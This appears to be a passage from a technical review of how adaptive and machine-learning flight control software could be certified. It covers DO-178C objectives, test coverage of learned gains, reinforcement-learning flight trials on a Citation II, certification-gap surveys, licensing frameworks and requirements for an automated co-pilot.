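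Derived requirements add to the difficulty, and Honeywell wanted the software and safety teams to assess them jointly. For example, the programmers might choose how often the computer updates its command, which it holds constant between updates. This apparently routine choice can determine which learned gains are safe. With *a* = 1 and no other delay, the one-variable loop is stable at twenty updates a second for any fixed gain between 1 and about 40. The upper limit falls to about 10 at five updates a second and to about 4 at two.

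Traceability has a similar weakness. The gain update would trace neatly to a requirement, but developers also use tracing to show that the requirements capture all the intended behaviour and that the code does nothing else. This is harder to show for the adaptive controller because its behaviour depends partly on values it learned earlier in the flight.

DO-178C also has two objectives for parameter data, such as a configuration file loaded separately from the program. Engineers must show that the file is correct and complete, and that they have verified all of it. Honeywell lists both among the harder objectives but does not discuss them separately. Learned gains resemble the data in such a file, but the controller writes them after the last opportunity to check them.

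Learned values can also affect timing and memory. The one-variable update takes the same time whatever *k* is, but an algorithm that repeats a calculation until it converges may take longer with some learned values than others. Engineers need to know the longest time it could take, and Honeywell judged this harder to work out and to test.

The appendix proposes much the same remedies for nearly every harder objective: model checking, static analysis, generating code from a specification, analysis during operation, and compositional verification, in which engineers prove properties of the parts and combine the results. It doesn't match techniques to objectives, so a developer would still have to do that. More specifically, it proposes using the system engineers' mathematical model directly as the software requirements. Nobody then has to translate a model already proved stable into prose,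 a step in which the stability property could be lost.

### Tests and coverage

Normal tests of the example controller would have to cover both its inputs and its learned values, and robustness tests would have to expose unintended behaviour across both. The correct result of a test also depends on whether the controller has converged. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expected that authorities would have to accept a combination of testing, analysis and simulation.

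The one-variable gain update contains no decisions, so a developer could meet the structural coverage objectives for it with a single test at one learned value. Alves and colleagues later described the same weakness in structural coverage for neural networks.

In the appendix, Honeywell suggests using formal proofs to verify every path through the program, but notes that this would still fall short of modified condition/decision coverage and would not deal with decisions that do not cause a branch. Honeywell therefore wanted a separate measure of how much of the learned state space the verification had covered.

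### Objectives judged no harder, and two left blank

Honeywell was definite about only one of the easier objectives, which is producing the finished program and installing it on the target computer. It qualified the others with "might not" or "possibly". The appendix gives no reasons, but most of these objectives do not depend on the value of a learned gain. Standards govern how engineers write requirements and code. Partitioning must stop one program from corrupting another, whatever either program calculates. The integration check is meant to find mistakes in assembling the program.

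Honeywell is less convincing on the objective that requires testers to confirm that results are correct and explain any discrepancy. It thought this was possibly no harder for an adaptive system, but in the previous row it warned that testers will have difficulty predicting the correct result. If a result differs from the prediction, the code may be wrong, or the tester may have assumed the wrong learned state.

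The column for difficulties is blank for two objectives. The first requires tests of the data and control that pass between software components. The second requires a check of any code added by the compiler that does not trace to the source. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that resources were limited and that they could not reach a conclusion on some objectives. The first would probably be harder to meet with an adaptive controller, because the controller receives learned gains from another component, and a test with one set of gains shows little about the others. The second probably would not be harder, since engineers can compare compiled code with its source without knowing any learned value.

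### A mismatch on tools

The main text and the appendix differ on tool qualification. In the main text, Wilkinson and colleagues write that they found no need to amend the guidance in DO-178C or DO-330. The last row of the appendix, however, lists difficulties in qualifying two kinds of tools, those that automatically generate adaptive code and those meant to simulate all operating conditions or the complete evolving behaviour of the software. The space for solutions in that row is empty.

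Both statements can be true, since guidance may be sound but hard to follow. But the difficulty matters more here than for ordinary software, because Honeywell's approach replaces tests with the output of tools. If engineers use the system model as the requirements and generate code from it, an error in the code generator could invalidate the stability proof. If they rely on a simulator to explore the learned states, someone has to show that the simulator does not miss any important ones.

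### How large the testing problem is

If a controller learned eight gains and testers tried each one at 20 levels, there would be 20⁸, or 2.56 × 10¹⁰, combinations. Testing every combination in 1,000 flight conditions, at 1,000 tests a second, would take about 811 years. These figures are only illustrative, because Honeywell did not calculate how long exhaustive testing would take.

Testers of ordinary software avoid such numbers by using equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the program should treat alike. For the gear warning, they can let one altitude stand for all those from 0 to 499 feet and add tests at the boundary. If they could divide each of the eight gains into three classes, they would have 3⁸, or 6,561, settings to try. Testing every setting at the same 1,000 flight conditions would take less than two hours in a very fast simulation, but more than twelve years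 on one real flight computer at a minute per test.

Testing one value from each class works only if the controller behaves uniformly within the class. Suppose two control surfaces affect the same motion equally, so that only the sum of their gains matters, and the loop becomes unstable when the sum passes 15. Each gain can range from 0 to 10. Testers divide both ranges into thirds and test the midpoints. Gains of 8.3 and 5 add up to 13.3, so that test passes. But the same two classes contain gains of 10 and 6.6, which add up to 16.6 and make the loop unstable.

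Even thorough tests at fixed gains can miss a failure that occurs when the gains change. For example, a pitch oscillation might follow θ″ = −*k*θ apart from slight damping, where θ is the nose's angle from level and the controller sets *k*. The oscillation dies away if *k* stays at either 1 or 4. But if *k* is 4 whenever the nose swings back towards level and 1 whenever it swings away, each swing is nearly twice as large as the last. The classes would therefore have to account for how the gains change over time as well as their values.

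Honeywell reported that completing its approach would require a method of forming classes and a measure of coverage, and that neither was known. The appendix mentions classes based on continuity, presumably the idea that nearby gains produce similar behaviour, but does not explain how to find their boundaries.

### Whether such a technique exists now

Researchers have since developed several partial answers, but none is the method Honeywell wanted for flight control. The closest is a way of proving that a whole region of learned values meets a requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with a trained neural network and sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, which together form a box. For each example in a data set, the program calculates bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in the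 box. It then looks for the largest box in which the worst case still meets the requirement. The network can go on learning by any method, because the program moves any update that leaves the box to the nearest point inside it. This is similar to Honeywell's range limiter, but with a proof that values within the ranges meet the requirement on the data set.

For certification, engineers might not need to classify every possible gain if they can show that the controller always stays within one region where all gains are safe.

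Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition and text classification. They required average accuracy on data resembling the examples, whereas stability concerns how an aircraft and its controller affect each other over time. Average accuracy is also poor evidence about very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in a billion, testers would need about three billion independent cases without a failure. The calculated bounds also loosen in larger networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change.

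Sampling is easier to apply to a controller but gives weaker evidence. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (2026) describes a region of settings for a controller with four gains. The method simulates the controlled system from a fixed set of starting conditions. It accepts a setting if a simplified model predicts the motion accurately enough and the motion stays within operating limits. The region is the hull around the accepted settings. The paper notes that an untested setting inside it could still fail the criterion, and the example with two control surfaces shows why this matters.

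Another approach divides a space into smaller pieces until a proof succeeds in each. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) does this for a neural controller, splitting the range of possible system states but not the ranges of the learned parameters. Splitting those too would take much more computation, since halving the ranges of eight gains produces 256 pieces, and halving them again produces 65,536.

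Engineers can also narrow the range of learned gains before testing it. For certain linear systems, *Model reference adaptive control for state and input constrained linear systems* (2023) proves bounds on these gains. Designers can use the bounds before building the controller to check whether the actuators will be strong enough, although this check is more conservative than one made during operation. Testers can focus on gains within the bounds, but a conventional test campaign would still have infinitely many to consider.

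For some designs, verifying the guarantees directly may be more practical than measuring coverage. Honeywell had suggested an L1 adaptive controller for a future demonstration. In *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library*, Song, Li and colleagues (2023) analyzed an L1 controller for an 18-dimensional quadrotor model, using a tool that calculates which states a system can reach. They described the work as in progress and reported that the tool could verify the controller's theoretical performance and robustness guarantees.

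*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such guarantees for L1 and model reference control typically assume that the unknown quantities stay constant or change slowly. Sudden damage breaks that assumption just when the aircraft most needs the controller.

### The three-step strategy

Overall, Honeywell recommends that engineers first make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. They then turn its claims into system requirements, and finally show that the software meets those requirements, using formal methods and mathematical models along with tests. This approach does not depend on covering every learned value.

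In the one-variable example, the safety case might claim that the aircraft remains stable after any damage that raises *a* from 1 to at most 1.5. The engineers would need evidence of which kinds of damage keep *a* within that limit. In the second step, they would write requirements on the three points that Wilkinson and colleagues highlight: when adaptation may begin, which values the controller may learn, and what happens if it leaves that range. For example, the controller may adopt learned gains only after a trigger, must keep *k* between 2 and 10, and must return to a gain of 3 if it detects a violation.

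The software team then has the much easier job of proving that the program never uses a gain outside 2 to 10. This is a modest task for static analysis, and the result holds whatever the controller learns. The main attraction of the strategy is that the team can check the few lines of code that restrict the learned values instead of the infinitely many values the controller could learn.

The hard questions are now in the first two steps, where the engineers must show that the chosen damage limit is realistic. With more than one variable, they must also show that the aircraft stays stable as the gains change within their ranges, since the pitch example was stable at each fixed value but unstable when the controller switched between them. These questions concern aerodynamics and control, so it makes sense to give them to system engineers, but Honeywell did not answer them for its example.

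### Whether the rules could stay as they are

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that these methods fit within the existing regulatory framework and that no major change was necessary. They asked for a method of building safety cases to be added to ARP4761 and for new policy to recognise DO-178C, which the FAA has since recognised. They were probably right in a narrow sense, because the regulations do not prescribe a method of software development and DO-333 already allows developers to use formal analysis in place of some tests.

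But their evidence does not fully support the claim. They had not finished the comparison with DO-178C, and they listed as future work determining whether some objectives would require additional methods or constraints. Until they settled that, they could not know how much of the guidance would have to change.

The missing coverage measure is a larger difficulty. DO-178C has no objective for how much of a learned state space a developer must verify. If Honeywell was right that such a measure is necessary, someone would have to define it and decide how much coverage each design assurance level requires. The DO-178B committee made similar decisions about structural coverage, and they became a central part of the standard, so the equivalent for learned values would probably be a major addition too.

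According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the available tools also could not fully show that the compiled program on its target computer met its requirements or its worst-case time limits. Few developers knew how to use formal methods. The team had not tried its approach on a real system, and recommended a demonstration up to and including flight tests. The abstract of *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, the 2013 version of the study, describes the work as preliminary. A more cautious conclusion would have been that the team knew of no rule that had to change, provided someone could supply the missing techniques.

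### Flight tests on a Citation II

Flying a learning controller is easier than certifying one, and NASA had flown one on an F-15 before Honeywell began its study. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* says the aim was to improve performance in normal flight and keep the aircraft stable after failures such as a locked control surface. Flights from 2006 to 2008 compared the aircraft with and without its adaptive neural network. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the programme raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

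More recently, researchers from the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft flew a controller that started each trial with no model of the aircraft. They used a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under CS-25, the European specifications for large aircraft. TU Delft and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate the jet as a research aircraft with an experimental fly-by-wire system. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first automatic flight control system based on online reinforcement learning to fly on a CS-25 aircraft.

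The controller learns in two stages. It first estimates how small changes in the aircraft's motion and controls affect the next moment:

Δ*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *F*Δ*x*ₜ + *G*Δ*u*ₜ.

Here *x* is the state of the aircraft, *u* is the position of the control surfaces, and Δ marks a change since the previous time step. The controller continually updates the matrices *F* and *G* from sensor data. It also learns a matrix *P*, which it uses to estimate a combined measure of future tracking error and control effort from a given state as *x*ᵀ*Px*. It then chooses the control change with the lowest expected value of this measure.

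Some of the difficulties described in Honeywell's appendix arose on the aircraft. The flight computer ran a thousand cycles a second, so the researchers had to optimise the large matrix calculations to fit each step into one millisecond. They updated *P* only twenty times a second. The controller also needed informative signals, so the team added a small sinusoidal movement to the control commands. Honeywell had hoped to avoid disturbing the aircraft in this way by letting the controller learn before it took over.

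The team flew 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists all of them and marks 29 as meeting the design specifications. The marking is fairly generous, since the paper passes the first trial despite an oscillating response and describes the third as the first success.

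Four of the eight trials in November 2022 failed. In two of the failures, the controller learned a model with the wrong sign, and in one of those it gave inverted commands. The third trial, which succeeded, took place between those two at nearly the same speed and altitude. Engineers could change settings between trials, so these were not exact repeats, but they show how different the learned state can be under similar flight conditions.

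The early roll trials failed for another reason. The controller first moved the ailerons in a set pattern to identify the aircraft's response, but the response was not symmetrical, and the aircraft drifted away from level flight before the learning converged. The team changed the pattern and shortened the learning phases. In the next roll trial, the training phase was so short that the controller fixed its parameters before they converged, and the aircraft again left level flight. Roll trials succeeded after the team let the controller keep learning throughout.

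The researchers then changed the aircraft's configuration. The controller remained stable with the landing gear down or the flaps at 15 degrees, and with the flaps at 40 degrees it tracked its roll commands with slight oscillation. Its learned parameters differed most from their normal values at 40 degrees, which suggests that it was adapting to the new aerodynamics. In December 2023, the team also moved the flaps and gear while the controller was running. The controller handled the gear movement and 15 degrees of flap, but both trials that continued to 40 degrees failed.

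Before flight, Konatala and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the combination of errors in the aircraft model that made tracking worst, then retuned the controller against that case. This is a practical alternative to testing every combination of errors, since the search focuses on the errors likely to cause trouble, but it can miss a bad case. The algorithm could also change a control surface's effectiveness by only up to 10% and the aircraft's pitch inertia by only up to 5%, far less than serious damage might.

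The team did not test four of the controller's 15 specifications: disturbance rejection in wind and turbulence, response quality such as overshoot, tolerance of engine failure, and handling qualities. During the trials, the controller handled one axis at a time and followed automatically generated commands, with no pilot input. An engineer monitored the data and could intervene. The software ran under Ubuntu Linux on a computer with an ordinary Intel processor, and the researchers did not attempt to satisfy DO-178C objective by objective. The demonstration Honeywell recommended therefore has yet to be done, although these flights provide the kind of experience that Jacklin had found missing.

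The researchers were also less confident than Honeywell about existing guidance. They found no established analytical method for assessing the quality of an adaptive control law. EASA had by then written guidance for machine learning, but Konatala and colleagues said it covered systems that assist or work with people and excluded more autonomous ones like theirs.

Some newer designs give learning a smaller role. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* proposes keeping a conventional model-based controller to stabilise an unmanned aircraft and using reinforcement learning only to adjust the controller's commands. This is similar to the adaptive augmentation described in the Honeywell study.

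## Rockwell Collins and SIFT's survey of adaptive and AI algorithms

In a March 2015 survey, Bhattacharyya and colleagues categorised the adaptive and intelligent algorithms that civil aircraft might use and looked for certification gaps in each category. Honeywell had analysed one controller. Bhattacharyya's team expected unmanned aircraft to share airspace with crewed ones, with software making high-level decisions that pilots normally make. They also expected crewed aircraft to become more autonomous. In June 2015, the same five authors presented a ten-page conference paper in Denver that focused on unmanned aircraft.

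### Two families of algorithms

The survey separates adaptive control from artificial intelligence (AI), which includes machine learning and neural networks. Adaptive control is meant to keep an aircraft safe and steady in adverse conditions, while the AI algorithms would take over decisions. Honeywell had already described the main adaptive control designs.

Suppose an unmanned cargo aircraft loses part of an aileron. An adaptive controller raises its gain until the aircraft rolls as it should. A planning program then compares the airfields within reach and picks one, and a neural network checks the camera image to see whether the runway is clear.

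A few numbers in the controller change during the flight. The network's parameters change only if it keeps learning after its training. The planner's code and data can stay fixed while it works out a new route for each emergency, but its behavior is still hard to predict because there are so many possible emergencies. A survey that includes such programs therefore has to cover certification problems unrelated to learning.

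The controller's designers can also write down the response they want and measure how far the aircraft departs from it, as in the one-variable example. The planner's designers have no such reference, because no equation gives the right airfield.

### Four certification gaps

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reviews ways to verify machine learning in cars. It groups the challenges from the 2015 report under four headings: comprehensive requirements, verifiable requirements, documented design and transparent design.

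Current standards call for requirements that completely describe the software's behaviour, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues considered the hardest challenge. DO-178C depends on complete requirements because reviewers and testers judge all later work against them.

The planner shows why completeness is difficult even without learning. Suppose it scores each route as *t* + *wp* and picks the lowest score, where *t* is the flying time in minutes, *p* is the number of those minutes spent over houses, and *w* is the weight given to *p*. One airfield is 20 minutes away, with 6 minutes over houses, and another is 35 minutes away, with 1 minute over houses. Their scores are 20 + 6*w* and 35 + *w*, which are equal when *w* is 3. The planner picks the nearer airfield if *w* is below 3 and the farther one if *w* is above 3.

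A programmer can implement this formula in a few lines, and a tester can predict the result for any *w*. But a system requirement to "choose the safest airfield" does not supply a value for *w*. In DO-178C's terms, the value is a derived requirement that must go back to the safety assessors, who have to decide how much risk to people on the ground to accept in exchange for fifteen fewer minutes in a damaged aircraft. A pilot makes that judgement without a written rule, but for software to make it, someone has to write the rule or let the program learn it from examples.

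Developers cannot write a full description of what the network that checks the runway must recognize. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nobody can specify which of these show a clear runway, so the developers collect labelled examples and train the network on them. The examples partly replace detailed requirements, but they cover almost none of the possible images, and the training process determines how the network classifies the rest.

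Developers may be unable to write verifiable requirements because they cannot say at the design stage what result would count as passing a test. The report also raised a problem with structural coverage. This measurement suits programs that consist of a sequence of instructions, but its meaning for AI algorithms is unclear.

The difficulty Honeywell had met with learned gains also affects programs that never learn. Some AI programs store their knowledge as rules, such as one that excludes short runways after a brake failure, and use a general routine to apply them. Testers can run every line of that routine with only a few rules. But if the full set of rules refers to 30 yes-or-no facts about the flight, there are more than a billion combinations of those facts, and two rules that agree in every test may conflict in a combination that nobody tried. If developers treated the rules as parameter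 data, DO-178C's separate objectives for that data might cover them, but developers would still need to decide what it means to verify the set completely.

Certification requires detailed design records, but developers of adaptive algorithms have rarely worked with that requirement in mind. The problem is worse for AI software, which is often open source and written by scattered groups of volunteers. An aircraft manufacturer would have to reconstruct the documentation and traceability afterwards.

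Of the four gaps, this looks the most open to ordinary effort. A company with enough money could write the planner again from documented requirements. A trained network is different, because documenting its code would leave its learned numbers unexplained. The slides Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), by Darren Cofer, one of the survey's authors, state flatly that nothing in the source code of a learned component can be traced to design intent. (Collins Aerospace is the successor to Rockwell Collins.)

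**Transparent design.** Regulators expect a design they can understand and a conventional implementation. New adaptive algorithms make the whole system more complex, and so harder to understand and trust. Many are also non-deterministic, which makes it harder to show that the program does nothing beyond its requirements. Coverage analysis could expose the stray line in the gear-warning program, but unwanted behavior in a neural network is not contained in a line of code that an analyst could find and remove.

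The car industry faces similar gaps. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry, who confirmed that the automotive standard ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. Like DO-178C, that standard calls for inspecting source code and measuring structural coverage. Amending a few objectives in DO-178C would therefore probably not be enough, because the difficulty lies in the method both standards share, which is to specify the behaviour first and then check the code against it.

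### What a broad survey gains and loses

Because Honeywell chose a narrow subject, it could work through DO-178C objective by objective and name techniques for each safety property of its controller. Its appendix is specific enough that an engineer can disagree with a particular row. General headings such as "transparent design" are harder to test and give a developer less guidance. Honeywell could also aim for stability, a precise property, but no single property could serve as the goal for planners, rule-based programs and neural networks alike.

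But Honeywell studied only one controller, deliberately picking a design that was easy to limit and model, and left out networks trained before flight. Its optimistic conclusion that the existing framework needed no major change rests partly on those choices. The survey included algorithms for which nobody has an accurate model of correct behaviour, which makes it much harder to turn a safety case into precise requirements.

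The two studies agree on the most important point. Honeywell's *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* identified the high-level requirements and the constraints on the system as the main problem, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues also put requirements first. This conclusion is more credible than it would be from either study alone because they drew on different material, though both teams came from firms that build or study such systems and knew the same standards well.

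### Formal methods and other partial remedies

In the conference paper, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed mitigation strategies that "may make it possible" to overcome the challenges. One possible remedy was formal methods, which Cofer knew particularly well. He had served on the committee that wrote DO-178C and helped develop DO-333, its formal methods supplement, according to AIAA's speaker profile *Darren Cofer*.

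Proofs under DO-333 help most with verifiable requirements. For example, the planner's last step might reject any route that would leave less than 30 minutes of fuel. Engineers could prove that this step always rejects such a route, whatever the value of *w* and however the planner found it. They would not need to define the best airfield, and the proof would hold for every emergency the model covers.

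The proof would not show that the planner chooses good routes, or that it chooses any route. A planner that rejected every route would satisfy the fuel requirement, even if the aircraft then circled until it ran out of fuel. Formal methods therefore do not solve the problem of writing complete requirements. They are also little help in verifying a network that recognises runways, because engineers would first need to define mathematically what a clear runway looks like in a camera image.

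Five years after the survey, Cofer, who had helped write the rules for using formal methods, warned in a slide presentation that developers of learned components could not rely on structural coverage, or yet on formal methods. He recommended runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned component and can switch to a safe alternative. Developers would then use formal methods to verify the architecture around the network, a much smaller job than verifying the network itself.

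The prospects for certifying less critical software have improved since then. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown selected machine-learning applications, including one that classifies runway signs, to be compatible with conventional processes up to level C. The paper also cites a systematic review of certification methods, which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and design restrictions each address only some of the objectives, and that none is enough at every level of criticality. The cargo aircraft's planner and runway check could well belong at a higher level than C, because a wrong output from either might destroy the aircraft.

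### Licensing a machine

Aviation already entrusts decisions like the planner's to pilots whose behaviour nobody has specified completely. In his 2012 briefing for Rockwell Collins, Cofer defined certification as legal recognition that "a product, service, organization or person" complies with the requirements. The authority checks an aircraft type's design against standards, while a pilot has to pass examinations and show skill in flight. Several participants at NASA's 2016 workshop wanted to approve autonomous systems in the same way as pilots.

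Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed this idea further in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They wrote it for the Air Force Research Laboratory at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the American government on defence. They start from the driving licence, which permits a driver to use certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes, based on evidence such as the driver's age, training, road test and record. The licence shows that the authority has enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not that the driver will never crash. In the same way, an authority would license a particular system for stated missions and environments, operated in a stated way. The licence would often cover a team of people and machines.

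#### Licences that grow in stages

Their example is an unmanned aircraft that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off its path and make it misjudge its speed, which becomes dangerous near trees and buildings. The first licence would therefore cover light winds over flat ground. Later ones would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and only the last would cover general use.

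The restriction on combining the two makes sense because testing each hazard separately does not show that the aircraft can handle both at once. For example, an aircraft might drift 10 metres off its path in light wind and 30 metres in strong wind, when the trees leave 20 metres of clearance on either side. It would pass every test among trees in light wind and every test over open fields in strong wind, but it would hit a tree if it flew among them in strong wind.

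Limited licences address the survey's hardest gap because developers need complete requirements only for the conditions on the licence, not for everything the aircraft might meet. But someone has to make sure the aircraft stays within those conditions. If the wind rises during a flight, the aircraft needs a reliable way to detect the change and a safe way to stop the mission, and engineers have to verify both.

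#### The evidence behind a licence

Tate and colleagues propose basing each licence on a set of dependability cases rather than a single examination. These cases extend Honeywell's recommended safety case to cover claims about security, effectiveness and other qualities. Any such claim can be broken down into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. The planner's fuel limit is a safety claim. The planner that rejects everything could satisfy it, but would fail a liveness claim that the planner always produces some route in time.

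The evidence could include proofs, test results, the system's record in similar conditions and perhaps the developer's record. Tate and colleagues want to judge the tests with what they call normative oracles. An oracle combines a standard of good behaviour, a method of comparing the system's actions with it and a way to express the result, which they liken to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle can work in hindsight. For example, it is difficult to choose a path through rough ground but easy to see afterwards that a vehicle has got stuck.

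This makes it easier to state pass criteria in advance. A tester who cannot say which airfield the planner should choose can still fail the planner if the aircraft runs out of fuel. It works less well when a poor choice happens to cause no harm. An oracle that checks only the outcome would pass a planner that sent a damaged aircraft over a town if no parts fell off.

Engineers can also build an oracle into the aircraft as a monitor, but then they need a new way to check the monitor. Tate and colleagues give an example from the equipment that broadcasts the Boeing 787's position. Developers built a check for misaligned data packets into the routine that corrected them. They set no performance standard for that routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

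In the companion volume to the framework by Tate and colleagues, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki describe formal methods that suit systems with some randomness. One is statistical model checking, which runs a simulation many times and counts how often the system meets a requirement. Rare failures take many runs to measure. If an aircraft fails once in a million flights, testers need about 100 million simulated flights to see 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 10%.

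Importance sampling can shorten the work by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting the result afterwards. Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe gust, one in 100 of those flights fails, and no other flights fail. Testers who simulate only flights with severe gusts need about 10,000 runs to see 100 failures, instead of about 100 million. They then divide the failure rate they observe by 10,000. This saving depends on knowing what causes the failures. If the planner also fails in calm air for an unforeseen reason, these simulations will not show it.

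#### Licences for systems that keep learning

A system that learns can change so much that the evidence for its licence no longer applies. Tate and colleagues therefore call for periodic recertification and say that such systems may have no "end of test phase". Edmonson and Chaki go further and expect most learning systems to need continuous certification. Similarly, when requirements change during development, engineers have to change the design and then renew any licence whose supporting argument the change has undermined.

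Repeat checks are less reassuring for software that can change substantially in one flight than for human pilots, who also learn after they qualify. Identical controllers can learn different gains from different gusts, so an airline with 200 such aircraft would have 200 controllers to recertify, and each could change again on the next flight. An authority could avoid this by licensing only systems whose learning stays within limits that engineers have already verified, but that leaves Honeywell's problem of finding those limits.

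#### What an examiner takes for granted

The main objection to licensing is that a test may reveal less about a machine than about a person. A flying examiner who sees a candidate make a few landings can presume that the candidate would also recognise a flooded runway, understand an unusual warning from a controller and notice smoke. The examiner need not test these abilities because candidates have the ordinary abilities of human adults and have lived among other people for years, whereas a machine may have none of these abilities.

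Suppose a landing system learned from pictures in which every runway had its lights on. It may have learned to find lights rather than runways. It could then make 50 perfect test landings at lit airfields and fail at the first one with a power cut. Even if the tests were well chosen, 50 independent landings without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Passengers would not accept that rate. When examiners test human pilots, they rely on what they already know about how people behave rather than on such figures.

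Borg and colleagues describe a proposal for a classifier to withhold its answer and call a human when its confidence is low. But many classifiers base their confidence on how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes, and this measure is unreliable where there were few training examples. A common formula gives a confidence of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* is the input's score. An image unlike anything in the training data may happen to score 8, which gives a confidence of 99.97%.

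Costello (2020) observed a related divide in the US Navy, which clears aircraft for flight through an engineering process that reduces risk but qualifies pilots largely on trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting the pilot to make good decisions when something goes wrong. The pilot is also ultimately responsible for the aircraft, and Costello points out that an autonomous system removes the person with that responsibility.

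It is also unclear how good the machine would have to be. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* notes that human pilots vary widely in ability, so "as good as a pilot" does not define a pass mark. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) calls for evidence that an AI system replacing a pilot performs at least as well as a human, including in unforeseen situations. An examiner can test the system on situations its developers did not expect, but not on situations that neither they nor the examiner thought of.

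Machines are in some ways easier to test than pilots. Testers can put a system through millions of simulated flights, stop it at any moment and inspect its internal values, none of which is possible with a pilot. If the system does not learn in service, the results apply to every copy, but every copy also shares any flaw the tests miss, whereas pilots trained at the same school do not all make the same mistake at the same time.

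Tate and colleagues largely avoid the objection by asking for much more than an examination. Their framework includes formal methods during development, explicit requirements, monitoring in flight and a tested design, so it is more like certification than the comparison to a driving licence suggests. Like certification, it depends on good requirements, and they acknowledge that current practice does not usually produce requirements complete and clear enough to generate the oracles automatically. They also acknowledge that the research offered few concrete ways to combine licences for parts into a licence for the whole system. Licensing by stages looks useful for limiting what a new system may do while evidence builds up, but it is much less convincing as a way to approve a machine without first saying what it should do.

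Military testers have since adopted some of the same ideas. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, recommends testing repeatedly to build up evidence and to keep checking whether a system remains trustworthy. It still lists as an open problem that testers don't know how AI components whose workings they cannot see will perform in untested situations.

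In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues of the engine maker GE Aerospace and its sister company GE Vernova apply an alternative approach called Overarching Properties, in which developers argue that a system has a few general properties instead of meeting a long list of objectives. Their test case is an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway.

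## Honeywell and SRI's automated co-pilot: what it must do and how it could cause harm

To license software as a co-pilot, an authority would first need to know what a co-pilot does. Honeywell and SRI studied this in Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (ARIAS), the project behind the 2018 report by Alves and colleagues. They did not build a software co-pilot, but tried to write down the work it would take over if it replaced one of two pilots and the ways it could cause an accident.

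### Why losing a pilot changes the safety problem

Today one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, talks to air traffic control and handles tasks such as lowering the landing gear. The two can swap roles, so an automated co-pilot would have to be able to do both.

A conventional autopilot can disconnect when its readings conflict because a pilot is there to take over, but a lone pilot may be fighting a fire or may have collapsed. Even a pilot who is free to take over may be poorly prepared. If the software has been handling the weather, fuel and radio for six hours, the pilot has to work out the state of the flight before making any decisions.

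The change also makes reliability targets harder to meet. Engineers often assume that a flight depends on a critical function only briefly, such as for the few minutes of a landing. If a function fails once in a million hours, a flight that depends on it for three minutes has a 5 in 100 million chance of a failure in that time. A ten-hour flight that depends on it throughout has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is 200 times higher. Alves and colleagues therefore expect a shift towards equipment that keeps working after a fault, whereas much of today's automation only has to shut down.

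### Four challenges

Alves and colleagues group the difficulties under four headings: integration and autonomy, crew resource management, "never give up", and unconventional implementations.

Integration is a challenge because existing systems each do one well-defined job. The autothrottle holds a speed and the flight management system follows a route, but a pilot must decide that a line of storms calls for a new route, check that the fuel will last and ask the controller for permission. Much of the knowledge behind such decisions is tacit. Engineers could write explicit requirements for every phase and procedure, train the software on pilots' behaviour, or give it a model of a complete flight from which it works out its actions during the flight. Alves and colleagues expect the first two approaches, especially machine learning, to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances. A system that learns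 emergency procedures from examples learns only the procedures they contain. The researchers consider checking a model of a complete flight feasible, although that model would have to cover emergencies that nobody has listed.

Crew resource management is the practice by which pilots share tasks, speak up about problems and check each other's decisions. It dates from the 1978 crash of United flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. One principle is that somebody must always be flying the aircraft. *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, by Rushby, says that to hand over control, one pilot says "your airplane" and the other answers "my airplane".

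Software can follow a rule like that, but persuading a mistaken pilot is much harder. Research on explainable AI usually assumes a listener with no prior opinion. In the 1978 crash of Air India flight 855 off Mumbai, the pilot flying continued to misunderstand the situation despite strong contrary evidence and a colleague's attempts to point out the error. To help there, the software would need a model of what the pilot believes and a way to find the evidence most likely to change the pilot's mind. But Rushby also cites Qantas flight 32 in 2010, where the humans were right, so an automated co-pilot that never took the crew's advice would be dangerous too.

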